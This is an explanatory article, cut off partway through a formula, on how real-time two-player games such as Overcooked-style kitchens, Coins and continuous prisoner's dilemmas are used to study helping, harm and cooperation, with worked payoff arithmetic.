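# Real-time two-player games as a method for studying moral behaviour

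## Games, payoffs and real-time play

Real-time two-player games are experiments in which two players act in the same running game and can raise or lower each other's scores. A computer records what both do from moment to moment. Psychologists and economists use these games to study cooperation, fairness and helping. AI researchers use them to train artificial agents and test how those agents treat people. The method grew out of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

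Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted one such game from the video game *Overcooked* for *Culturally-attuned AI*. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen for 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions, and each soup adds ten points to the score of the chef who delivers it. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has a long walk to fetch them. Either chef can leave an onion for the other on a green square between the halves.

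In one possible round, a participant plays the left-hand chef. After twenty seconds, one soup has been served and the next needs one more onion. The other player (the partner) walks past the green square with empty hands, and an exclamation mark appears there as a call for help. Leaving an onion on the square would save the partner a trip, but it would take the participant a few seconds and perhaps mean one fewer soup before time runs out. The participant finishes the soup first, then goes back and leaves an onion.

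A researcher hopes to learn from many minutes of play how much of their own score people will give up for someone else, in what circumstances, and whether they give up more once the partner has helped them. Oliveira and colleagues kept the partner's side of the exchange constant by pairing participants with a program that they believed was another player.

### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is the points or money a player receives, which depends on what both players do. A minute of play in the kitchen can go in an enormous number of ways, so it is easier to begin with the smallest possible game, in which each player chooses once between two moves. A payoff matrix lists what both players earn in each of the four outcomes. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives these payoffs for the best-known case, the prisoner's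 dilemma. Each cell shows the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player earns 3 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, and the partner has the same payoffs. Two players who each try to maximise their own points will both defect and earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

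According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whenever a player gets the most from defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection and the least from cooperating alone. The exact payoffs do not matter as long as they keep this order. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an early experiment on the dilemma in 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether people would settle on the equilibrium of mutual defection, and the colleagues did not defect throughout.

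These particular payoffs can also arise from an exchange of help. Each player starts with one point and can give it up so that the partner receives three. If both do this, each ends with 3 points, and if neither does, each keeps 1. A player who helps alone ends with 0 and leaves the partner with 4. Cooperation therefore means giving help in which the helper gives up less than the partner gains, and the dilemma is that each player would rather receive help than give it.

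The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In other games, the players share a single reward, or one player's gain is always the other's loss. Leibo and colleagues sort mixed-motive games by the reason a player might have to defect. In Stag Hunt, a cooperator whose partner also cooperates earns 4 and would get only 3 by defecting, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. In Chicken, the reason is greed, since defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, while two defectors get nothing. The prisoner's dilemma gives players both reasons, so researchers studying moral behaviour cannot tell from the move alone whether a player defected out of greed or fear.

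### Help, harm and reciprocity

A player helps by raising the partner's payoff above a stated baseline, and harms by lowering it below that baseline. The baseline has to be stated because it can determine whether an action counts as help, harm or neither. If the baseline is what the partner would earn if the player did nothing, leaving an onion on the square is help, and ignoring the exclamation mark is neither help nor harm. Blocking the partner's way to the cooking pot, which chefs can do in the kitchen game of *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is harm. But if the baseline is what the partner earns when the player behaves as usual, a chef who has always shared onions harms the partner by doing nothing.

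In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis distinguish helping, where a player spends effort on a partner's goal, from collaboration, where players work towards a goal they share. The kitchen game is about helping because the chefs have separate scores. If both chefs were instead paid the sum of their scores, leaving the onion on the same square for the other chef would be collaboration, and even a player who cared only about their own pay would have a reason to do it.

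Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, separate one-way helping, such as donating to charity, from two-way cooperation, in which people see the benefit of a good joint result and coordinate to get it. People also use the word "cooperation" more broadly, to cover both.

Altruism and reciprocity concern what the helper expects. Altruism is helping at one's own expense without expecting a return. Reciprocity is helping those who have helped, or who may help later, and withholding help from others. Many authors use "altruistic" more loosely. Oliveira and colleagues apply it to any act that benefits someone else, even at the actor's own expense, and mention the absence of an expected return only for extreme cases. Putting the onion on the square is altruistic by their definition, but it is not yet clear whether it meets the stricter one, because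 the participant may be hoping for an onion back.

### When players can act

Players can behave quite differently under the same payoffs depending on when they may move and what they can see of each other. In a one-shot game, each player chooses once, without knowing the partner's choice, and the two do not meet again. Because neither can reciprocate later, this is the clearest test of what people do for a stranger. However, the researcher observes only one choice per person and learns nothing about how people respond to good or bad treatment.

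In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish what the partner did last time, so the researcher can look for reciprocity in the sequence of choices. However, generosity becomes hard to distinguish from investment in the partner's future cooperation. Behaviour also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they do, a self-interested player defects in the last round, because nobody can punish the defection. Both players can foresee this, so they have no self-interested reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game might always continue, a player can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect in every later round if the partner defects once.

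Rounds can also be short and timed. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an online platform with such rounds, in which participants move through a branching diagram of choices with a countdown at each branch. While one player chooses, the other privately predicts the choice. Researchers can therefore record what each player expected as well as what each player did, which free movement rarely allows. However, they cannot observe behaviour between the choices, because the available moves are fixed in advance and a player cannot start on one, waver and turn back in front of the partner.

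In a continuous-time game, either player may act at any moment instead of waiting for a turn. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) compares turn-based and continuous versions of a one-minute game. In the turn-based version, the minute is divided into periods, and players learn their partner's choice only when each period ends. In the continuous version, they see every switch almost immediately, and the rate at which they earn points changes with it. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) makes a similar comparison using a game in which two players move avatars toward two targets on a screen. In one condition, the players commit to a target before anyone moves, and in the other they can change course on the way.

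"Real-time" is a slightly broader term than "continuous-time". It includes any game that runs against a clock with moves visible as they happen, even if players take turns, as they do in Osborn Popp and Gureckis's game about two farmers.

Whether a player sees their partner's move before choosing often depends on chance and speed. In a penalty kick, for example, the goalkeeper tries to read the kicker's run-up while the kicker tries to read the goalkeeper. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020) describes such cases by the probability that each player sees the other's choice before making their own. The players move simultaneously if this probability is zero for both, and in a fixed order if one player always sees the other's choice and the other never does. Most live interaction falls between these cases,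 and waiting a little longer makes a player more likely to see the other's choice.

### From a matrix to a moving world

A chef's options depend on where the chef is standing and what is in the pot, so a two-by-two matrix cannot describe the kitchen game. Researchers describe games like this as Markov games. At each step the game is in a state, which in the kitchen would cover the chefs' positions, what they are carrying, the contents of the pots, anything on the green square and the time left. Both players act, and the state and their actions together determine what each player earns at that step and how likely each possible next state is. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) pictures each state as having its own payoff matrix, with the players' actions moving them from one matrix to the next.

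The notation here is from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which follows a 1994 definition by the computer scientist Michael Littman. When the players take joint action *a* in state *s*, player *j* receives a reward r_j(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A player's long-run payoff is the expected value of r_j(s₀, a₀) + γ r_j(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_j(s₂, a₂) + ⋯, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An ordinary matrix game is the special case with a single state.

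Real-time play also changes what "cooperate" refers to. The kitchen in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* has 3,420 states and five actions (four directions of movement and an all-purpose "interact"), none of which is "help". Whether a step to the left is kind depends on what the chef is carrying and where the chef goes next. Leibo and colleagues conclude that cooperation is a property of policies, the rules by which a player picks an action in each situation, and not of single moves. To recover a payoff matrix, they label some policies cooperative and others defecting, let them play each other, and enter the long-run payoffs in the four cells. The labels depend on where researchers set a cut-off on a graded measure, such as how aggressive a policy is.

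### What real time gains and what it costs

The main argument for real-time games is that everyday help resembles a kitchen game more than a payoff matrix. The effort involved varies, because an onion may be on a player's way or require a detour. A button marked "cooperate" would not distinguish players who help only when it takes almost no effort from those who will cross the room. Chances to help also arise unannounced. Osborn Popp and Gureckis never told their participants that they could help each other, so the participants had to notice the chance before they could take it.

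Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond discrete social decisions* that real-time games also make intentions visible. Their commentary is about a game in which two people, seated face to face, collect targets on a transparent screen between them. Players decide while they are already moving. One can invite the other to join by heading for a target that takes two people to collect, and the other can accept, hesitate or veer away. Because the positions never reset, players make each choice in light of earlier concessions and slights. Li and colleagues are enthusiastic about the method, and much of their article is about future brain research, but the point about invitations doesn't depend on that research. A game with only final choices cannot record an offer that the partner turned down.

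A drawback of real-time games is that the same action can come from many motives. Everett and colleagues illustrate this with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger. He may have cared about the stranger, wanted the glow of having helped, hoped for a reward, thought of onlookers, or felt bound by a norm. Researchers use simple economic games to try to narrow these possibilities. The selfish choice in such games is obvious, so a player who passes it up presumably had some other reason. That inference is weaker in the kitchen game, where few people could tell in the moment which action would earn them most. A chef may share because they misjudged the time left, or mean to share and run out of time.

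Behaviour in these games also reflects skill. Li and colleagues list movement speed, path efficiency and differences in ability within a pair among the things that shape behaviour in continuous play. They see being able to study these factors alongside motives as an advantage, but it is an advantage only if researchers measure them. Otherwise a quick player, who loses little by giving up an onion, will look kinder than a slow one.

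### Social value orientation

One way to study players' motives is to measure them separately, outside the real-time game. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, estimate it from six choices about dividing points with another person. In one choice, the chooser takes any amount *x* between 50 and 100, and the other person gets 150 − *x*. Because the other person has no say, the chooser's expectations about their behaviour should not matter.

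The result is an angle. Average the points the chooser kept over the six choices, average the points the chooser gave, and subtract 50 from each:

angle = arctan[(average given − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

Someone who cares only about their own points scores near zero degrees. Murphy and colleagues call people altruistic above 57.15 degrees, prosocial between 22.45 and 57.15, individualistic between −12.04 and 22.45, and competitive below that. Competitive people will give up points to keep the other person behind. In an example from Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), a respondent at 22.8 degrees has a weight of 0.42, meaning that they value a point for the other person at 0.42 of a point for themselves.

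In the matrix above, cooperating loses that respondent 1 point and gives the partner 3, which the respondent values at 1.26, so cooperation is worthwhile whatever the partner does. The break-even weight is one third, or about 18 degrees, which is inside the individualist band, so even some people classified as individualists should cooperate here.

Actual choices follow the angle only loosely. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the measure and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239. This is probably partly because the arithmetic leaves out expectations. Everett and colleagues note that people may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they think the partner will. The weight can also change. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) studies how people's concern for someone shifts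 when they learn about that person's intentions or past behaviour. A chef who starts the minute indifferent to the partner may care more after finding an onion on the green square, and an angle measured beforehand will not reflect that change.

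## How a game lets one player help or harm the other

A player who cares about the partner can act on that concern only if the game lets them affect the partner's payoff. In the kitchen game, leaving an onion on the green square raises the partner's score only if the partner picks it up and finishes a soup before the minute ends. In other games, one press of a button gives the partner a point whatever the partner does. The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut described such differences by dividing each player's payoff into three parts.

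### Dividing a payoff into parts

Own control is the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what that player does. Fate control is the part that depends only on what the partner does. Joint control, which Kelley and Thibaut called behaviour control, is the part that depends on how the two choices combine. If two friends want to end up in the same café and do not mind which, their payoffs depend entirely on joint control, because all that matters is whether they choose the same one.

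Friedman and Oprea use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 10 points each, a lone cooperator earns 0, a lone defector earns *x*, and two defectors earn *y* each. In the setting they call Easy, *x* is 14 and *y* is 4. The player's payoffs, leaving out the partner's, are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 10 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 14 | 4 |

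Own control is the difference between the two row averages. Cooperating earns 5 points on average and defecting earns 9, so own control is 4 points in favour of defecting. Fate control is the difference between the column averages, 12 and 2, so the partner's choice changes the player's average payoff by 10 points. Joint control is the difference between the diagonal averages. The player averages 7 points whether the two choices match or differ, so joint control is zero.

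Because joint control is zero, the game is an exchange of fixed gifts. Each player can give up 4 points so that the partner receives 10. Stark (2010) describes the general form of this exchange, a standard model of cooperation in evolutionary biology, in which a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give the partner a benefit *b*. Friedman and Oprea's game has this form whenever *x* equals *y* + 10. Their Hard setting, with *x* = 18 and *y* = 8, also has this form, but a player gives up 8 points for the partner to receive 10.

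Their two remaining settings do not fit any fixed gift, because what a player pays and gives depends on what the partner does.

| Setting (*x*, *y*) | Own control | Fate control | Joint control | Cooperating with a cooperator | Cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (14, 4) | 4 | 10 | 0 | pay 4, give 10 | pay 4, give 10 |
| Hard (18, 8) | 8 | 10 | 0 | pay 8, give 10 | pay 8, give 10 |
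| Mix-a (18, 4) | 6 | 12 | −2 | pay 8, give 10 | pay 4, give 14 |
| Mix-b (14, 8) | 6 | 8 | 2 | pay 4, give 10 | pay 8, give 6 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each prefers the other's colour. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose that a player's own cap is worth *y* points to them, the other's cap is worth 10, and both together are worth *x*. Giving is a fixed gift if two caps are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. In Mix-b, they are worth less than the sum, perhaps because nobody can wear two caps at once. Rose's cap is then worth only 6 points to Bill if he has kept his own, and she loses 8 by giving it away, so her gift leaves the pair 2 points worse off. In Mix-a, two caps are worth more than the sum, as they might be to a collector who wants the set.

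Joint control can mislead a researcher inferring motives from play. The respondent mentioned earlier, for example, values a point for someone else at 0.42 of a point for themselves. In Easy, this person gives up 4 points to give 10, which are worth 4.2 to them, so they should always cooperate. In Hard, they should always defect. In Mix-b, they should cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector, because giving up 8 points to give 6 is not worthwhile to them. That looks like reciprocity, although their concern for the partner never changes. In Mix-a, the same person should help a defector and defect against a cooperator. A game in which cooperation is a fixed gift avoids this problem, because any difference in how a player treats cooperators and defectors must come from something other than the points the player gives up and the partner gains.

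### The minimal social situation

If own control and joint control are both zero, each player's payoff depends entirely on the partner. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) derives such a game from the prisoner's dilemma by replacing the two highest payoffs with 1 and the two lowest with 0. A player then earns 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. Helping or harming the partner does not change a player's own payoff, so in a single round, a player who understands the game has no self-interested reason to prefer either.

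In an everyday example from Colman and colleagues, Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son each morning, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. Neither parent knows that the children share their snacks at school. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese. Each parent's choice therefore determines whether the other parent's child will be ill, but has no effect on their own child's health.

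In 1956, the psychologists Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory built a game of this kind, which they called the minimal social situation, to find out whether reward and punishment alone could teach two people to cooperate. Siegel (1976) describes the experiment in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*. Two college students sat in separate booths, each with two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand. The experimenters told them to score as many points as possible and let each believe that nobody else was taking part. In fact, one button gave the other student a point, and the second gave the other student a shock. The students could press the buttons whenever they liked during the 25-minute session.

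By the end, pairs who received strong shocks gave each other points on about 65% of their presses. Pairs who received weak shocks did not learn to do so. Most of the learning came early, as point presses rose significantly relative to shock presses in the first five minutes but not over the whole session.

Later experimenters mostly replaced shocks with lost points, and free pressing with rounds in which both players chose before seeing any result. According to Colman and colleagues, the share of helpful choices typically reached about 75% after 200 rounds. Participants who were not told about their partner did not guess that they had one, and early experimenters confirmed this in interviews afterwards.

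### How helping can spread without anyone intending it

Thibaut and Kelley suggested that players in this situation follow a simple rule: repeat a choice after a reward, and change it after a harm. Suppose that Ann and Ben both follow this rule and press at the same time. There are three ways in which they can start:

- Both help in round 1. Both receive a reward, so they repeat their choices and go on helping.
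- Both harm in round 1. Both change their choices, and they help each other from round 2 onwards.
- Ann helps and Ben harms in round 1. Ann has received a harm, so she changes to harming. Ben has received a reward, so he repeats his choice. In round 2 they harm each other, so both change, and from round 3 onwards they help each other.

Mutual help therefore begins by round 3 at the latest. The same rule can fail if Ann and Ben take turns:

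| Turn | Player | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | help | arbitrary first choice |
| 2 | Ben | harm | arbitrary first choice |
| 3 | Ann | harm | received a harm after helping |
| 4 | Ben | help | received a harm after harming |
| 5 | Ann | harm | received a reward after harming |
| 6 | Ben | harm | received a harm after helping |
| 7 | Ann | help | received a harm after harming |
| 8 | Ben | harm | received a reward after harming |

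Turns 7 and 8 are the same as turns 1 and 2, so the sequence starts again. Ann and Ben get stuck in this cycle unless both help on their first turn, and in the cycle each helps only once in three turns. They get stuck because they never change at the same time. When Ann stops harming Ben, she rewards him for the harm he has just done, and he repeats it.

A 1962 experiment by Kelley and colleagues supports this analysis. Siegel reports that pairs who did not know about each other did better when they chose simultaneously than when they took turns. Pairs who knew they had a partner and how the points worked succeeded as often when taking turns as when choosing simultaneously, although they needed more rounds. Understanding the situation apparently let them escape a cycle that pairs following the simple rule could not.

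Real-time play has a similar problem. In a 1966 experiment that Siegel also describes, Rabinowitz, Kelley and Rosenblatt asked players to keep a red light off. Each press turned the partner's light on or off, and it stayed that way until the next press. If both lights are on and Ann presses first, Ben's light goes off and he has no reason to press, so Ann's light stays on. To help each other, they have to press at almost the same moment. More pairs succeeded when one player had fate control and the other player's effect depended on what both had chosen, because these pairs could reach the solution one press at a time.

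It is less clear whether people follow the rule. If they followed it strictly, every pair choosing simultaneously would be helping each other by round 3, but most take far longer and many never settle. Several experimenters found that people repeat a choice after a reward, but found no general tendency to change it after a harm. Based on computer simulations, Colman and colleagues suggested a looser version of the rule, in which players break it more often after harms than after rewards.

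Siegel's own results fit the rule less well. Ten of 19 pairs of children learned to help each other without any teaching, but the children followed the rule only about half the time and did not follow it more as they went on. Siegel suggests that they were trying out various rules, any of which might have brought rewards by chance. When she told five of the remaining pairs the rule, four began helping each other immediately.

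The experiments show that mutual help can develop between people who do not intend to help anyone. A player who gives the partner more points as a game goes on may have grown fonder of the partner, or may only have learned that pressing one button is usually followed by good results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to make sure players know how their actions affect the partner.

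### The Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm

The psychologist Don Cherek designed the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, a game in which participants can knowingly harm their partner, but doing so takes time they could spend earning points. Gramegna, Franca and Bolognini (2025), in *Modulating interhemispheric prefrontal dynamics of aggressive behavior*, used a 25-minute version to study the effects of brain stimulation. Each participant has three keys. Pressing the first 100 times earns a point, pressing the second ten times takes a point from the partner, and pressing the third ten times protects the participant's own points for a while.

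The partner is a program, but the experimenters tell participants that it is a person in the next room. The program occasionally takes a point from the participant. The experimenters also say that participants have been randomly assigned to the group that cannot keep stolen points. Stealing therefore seems to gain the participant nothing, and it uses up ten of the hundred presses needed to earn a point.

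The design's strength is that it separates three motives. A participant who wants more points should press the first key, and one who is worried about theft should press the third, which takes no more effort than stealing. A participant who steals instead has apparently chosen to lower the partner's score for its own sake.

In some versions, stealing does benefit the thief. Kruithof, Klaus and Schutter (2024), in *Cerebellar Asymmetry of Motivational Direction*, describe a game in which the first provocation comes after 30 seconds and later ones follow at random intervals of 6 to 45 seconds. Stealing and protecting both stop the provocations for 30 seconds, but the experimenters told participants about this effect only for protecting. Earning a point takes 50 presses, so ten presses on the stealing key give up a fifth of a point and save the participant roughly one point. A participant could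 learn to steal because the provocations stop afterwards, much as players in the minimal social situation learn which button to press. Wolfs, Van der Zwaag and colleagues (2023), in *The cerebellum during provocation and aggressive behaviour*, used the same undisclosed benefit in a game where a point took 40 presses.

Kruithof and colleagues count the presses on the stealing key, divide by all presses and by the number of provocations, and multiply by 1,000. A participant who received 15 provocations and made 6% of their presses on the stealing key would score 4, which is close to the average in the experiment. Dividing by provocations is meant to make participants comparable, but stealing reduces provocations. A participant with the same 6% but only 10 provocations would score 6. The score can therefore exaggerate differences between people who steal often and people who rarely do.

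Researchers also disagree about what the stealing key measures. Gramegna and colleagues call stealing aggression because it is meant to harm someone who would prefer to avoid the harm. Wolfs and colleagues call it an "act of retaliation". Retaliation can count as aggression on either view, so the disagreement is partly about words. It is also about what participants would do to a partner who had left them alone, which researchers cannot learn from the game as they usually run it.

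Gramegna and colleagues acknowledge that the game does not clearly separate reactions to provocation from attacks made for some other purpose, because participants can steal whenever they like. A participant who steals ten seconds after losing a point may be angry, may hope to discourage the partner, or may simply want to finish with the higher score. The timing of a theft only helps a little in telling these motives apart, because anger can last well beyond ten seconds. It would be better to count thefts made before the participant has lost any points, since these cannot be retaliation. The game that Wolfs and colleagues used already starts with 45 seconds free of provocation, and a longer opening would give participants more opportunity to steal unprovoked.

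Participants may also doubt that the partner is a real person. Gramegna and colleagues did not check for this. Kruithof and colleagues asked participants how old they thought the partner was and of what gender, and only one of 30 suggested a computer. But those questions imply that the partner is a person, so some participants may have had doubts they didn't mention. Gramegna and colleagues also point out that stealing reduces a participant's earnings, so frequent stealing may partly reflect participants misjudging what it costs them. Not all participants steal often, however. Wolfs and colleagues included only 19 of their 29 participants in their analysis of stealing, because the others stole too rarely.

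### Coins

In the game of Coins, a player can gain points by harming the partner. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) describes two players of different colours walking around a small room divided into squares. Coins in the two colours appear at random, and a player collects a coin by stepping onto it. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the partner's colour also takes 2 points from the partner.

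A player who thinks only of the next coin should take it whatever its colour. The pair's joint score rises by 1 point when a player takes a coin of their own colour and falls by 1 when they take one of their partner's. If both players take whatever is nearest, about half the coins will match the colour of the player who takes them, and the gains and losses will cancel out. The selfish artificial agents that McKee and colleagues trained behaved like this and had a joint score of around zero.

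The same arithmetic shows that Coins contains a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 20 coins appear, ten of each colour, which is close to the roughly 18 expected in a one-minute round of McKee and colleagues' game. A restrained player takes only coins of their own colour, while an indiscriminate player takes any coin. Suppose also that the players collect every coin between them and are equally quick, so they split evenly the coins they both try to take. The final scores are as follows, with the player's score first.

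| | Partner restrained | Partner indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Player restrained** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **Player indiscriminate** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

The −5, for example, is the score of a restrained player who collects only five of their ten coins and loses 10 points because the partner takes the other five. Dividing every score by 5 and adding 1 gives 3, 0, 4 and 1, which are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that introduced this subject. Restraint lowers a player's own score for the round by 5 points and raises the partner's by 15, whatever the partner does.

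### How much harm does taking a coin do?

When a player in Coins takes a coin of the partner's colour, the partner is worse off by an average of 2 + *p* points, where *p* is the probability that the partner would otherwise have collected the coin. The partner always loses 2 points and, if they were going to collect the coin, also misses the 1 point it would have brought. In the table above, somebody always collects every coin, so *p* is 1 and restraint gives the partner three times as many points as the player gives up.

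A researcher who scores harm therefore has to decide what would have happened otherwise. The value of *p* is high if the partner is two steps from the coin and low if the partner is across the room with five seconds left. A fixed score of 2 or 3 for every coin treats these cases alike. Comparing each act with what would have happened otherwise also means that a player sometimes harms the partner by taking a coin of their own colour, because the partner could have taken it for a point. Few people would call that harm, since the coin's colour seems to mark whose it is. To exclude such cases, the researcher has to assume that players are entitled to coins of their own colour, which does not follow from the payoffs alone.

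In two of their three experiments, McKee and colleagues added 2 to every payoff to remove losses, because people respond more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A player who takes a coin then gets 3 points whatever its colour. The partner gets 2 points if the coin is the collector's colour and nothing if it is the partner's own. McKee and colleagues write that raising every payoff equally keeps the structure of the dilemma.

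They are right if the players collect the same number of coins in every case. With 20 coins, each player's total rises by 40, whatever strategies the two choose. A player who shows restraint still gives up 5 points, and the partner still gains 15. Taking a coin that the partner would have collected still leaves the partner 3 points worse off.

This changes if some coins would stay on the floor, because nobody receives the extra 2 points for those. Taking the partner's coin always leaves the pair worse off under the original payoffs, but under the new ones the result depends on whether the partner would have collected it. Taking it gives the pair 3 points, while leaving it gives them 5 if the partner collects it and nothing otherwise, so taking it is better for the pair whenever the partner has less than a 60% chance of collecting it. Under the new payoffs, taking a coin that would have stayed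 on the floor also does the partner no harm. A player who grabs a distant coin of the partner's colour in the last seconds therefore harms the partner only under the original payoffs, and researchers who score both versions in the same way will miss the difference.

### Choices for the designer

People who design such games have to decide which actions go against the player's own interest, and those actions reveal the most about motives. In the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, that action is stealing, so researchers count thefts. In Coins, taking the partner's coin is profitable, and a player who does it may be greedy or hostile, or may not have noticed the coin's colour. Leaving the coin alone is more informative. In the minimal social situation, a player loses nothing by pressing either button, so helpful presses are no evidence of generosity even if the player knows what the buttons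 do.

Letting a player profit from harming the other makes a game more like most theft, but it hides any wish to harm for its own sake. Designers can add or remove the profit by changing one rule. If participants in Cherek's game could keep what they stole, ten presses would earn them a point, and nearly everyone would have a selfish reason to steal. Conversely, if taking the partner's coin in Coins earned the collector nothing, a player who crossed the room to take one would be spending time only to lower the partner's score. Running both versions of a game with the same people would show how much of the harm comes from greed.

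Designers also decide how much participants know about their effect on each other, and participants may need clear instructions to understand it. In 1957, Sidowski told some participants in the minimal social situation that another person controlled their points and shocks, but this made no difference. Kelley and colleagues later introduced the two players to each other and drew a diagram of how the points worked. Informed pairs succeeded significantly more often than uninformed ones, according to Siegel, although Colman and colleagues describe the increase in cooperation as small. Kelley and colleagues attributed the difference from Sidowski's result to their fuller explanation. This suggests that researchers should ask participants what they think their actions do instead of relying on the instructions.

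In real-time games, a player who does nothing usually still helps or harms the other. Some pairs in Sidowski's 1957 experiment could give each other only shocks, so no action was kinder than doing nothing. These pairs did not learn to use the harmless button, but they pressed less often and so received fewer shocks. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous game, the computer chooses each player's starting action at random and keeps it going until the player changes it. Half the players who never touch a key will therefore cooperate for the whole minute, and the other half will defect. A researcher who scores only the time spent cooperating would count some of these players as generous and others as selfish, although none of them had done anything.

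## How continuous time changes cooperation

Letting players answer each other's moves almost at once can turn a game in which nearly everyone defects into one in which most pairs cooperate most of the time. The best evidence comes from Friedman and Oprea's one-minute prisoner's dilemma, which tested whether fast reactions encourage cooperation. They were interested in price-fixing as much as in kindness. In the early 1990s, airlines began to use a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals do the same. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high and cost consumers up to 2 billion dollars.

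### The one-minute dilemma

The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in sessions of about ten people. In the continuous version, the computer showed every switch within a twentieth of a second, along with a graph of past choices. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, worth 50 cents. After each minute, the computer paired everyone again, anonymously and at random, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

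Each session had 32 games, with four payoff settings in random order: Easy (*x* = 14, *y* = 4), Mix-a (18, 4), Mix-b (14, 8) and Hard (18, 8). As before, *x* is what a lone defector earns and *y* is what each player earns when both defect.

Other participants played one of two slower versions, which had the same payoffs and also lasted one minute. In the first, the minute was divided into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds. Players saw each other's choices only at the end of each subperiod, and only the last choice in each subperiod counted. In the second, a one-shot version, players learned their partner's choice only at the end of the minute, and only the final choice counted. The table gives the median share of the minute in which both players cooperated, leaving out the first 12 games, when people were still learning.

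| Setting | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mix-a | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mix-b | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are a little less extreme than the medians, at almost 80% in continuous time, about 30% with eight subperiods and zero in one-shot play. The medians also don't show how much pairs differed in the eight-subperiod version. Nearly half of those pairs never cooperated at the same time, while about a third did so for at least three quarters of the minute. Payoffs had a large effect in this version but little effect in continuous time.

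### Inside the minute

Because the computer chose each player's first action at random, only a quarter of pairs began with both players cooperating. Of the others, 95% reached mutual cooperation at some point, and the median pair took 2.89 seconds to do so. Typically, one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. From five seconds into the minute until the last few seconds, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 100%.

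When one player stopped cooperating, the partner usually did the same, with a median response time of 0.621 seconds. These breakdowns rarely lasted unless the game was nearly over. When a player defected more than ten seconds before the end, that player was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases. In another 16%, the partner returned first, and the defector usually followed. Friedman and Oprea suggest that some of these defections were tests of whether the partner was paying attention. A few players switched to defection and back before their partner could react, which earned them a fraction of a penny each time.

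Almost half of the observations contain no break from mutual cooperation, and another 30% contain only one. The last break typically came with less than three seconds left.

### Why fast reactions protect cooperation

The reaction lag is the time a player needs to respond to the partner's move, as a share of the game's length. In the continuous version it is about 0.01, since players took roughly 0.6 seconds to respond in a 60-second game. With eight subperiods it is 0.125, because a player has to wait for the next subperiod, and in one-shot play it is 1.

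Friedman and Oprea describe most of what they saw as cutoff strategies. A player with a cutoff strategy cooperates until a chosen time and defects from then on. If the partner defects first, the player defects as soon as possible and does not return to cooperating. This is a simplification, since real players often did return. A player whose cutoff is the end of the game is never the first to defect.

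Suppose that Ann and Ben are cooperating, and that Ben plans to stop at time *u*, where 0 is the start of the game and 1 is the end. Write τ for the reaction lag. Ann's best reply is to stop at *u* − τ. She then earns *x* for one lag, and by the time Ben can respond, he would have stopped anyway. If she plans to cooperate to the end instead, Ben will defect first and she will earn nothing until she reacts. Her scores are:

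- stopping one lag before Ben: 10(*u* − τ) + *x*τ + *y*(1 − *u*)
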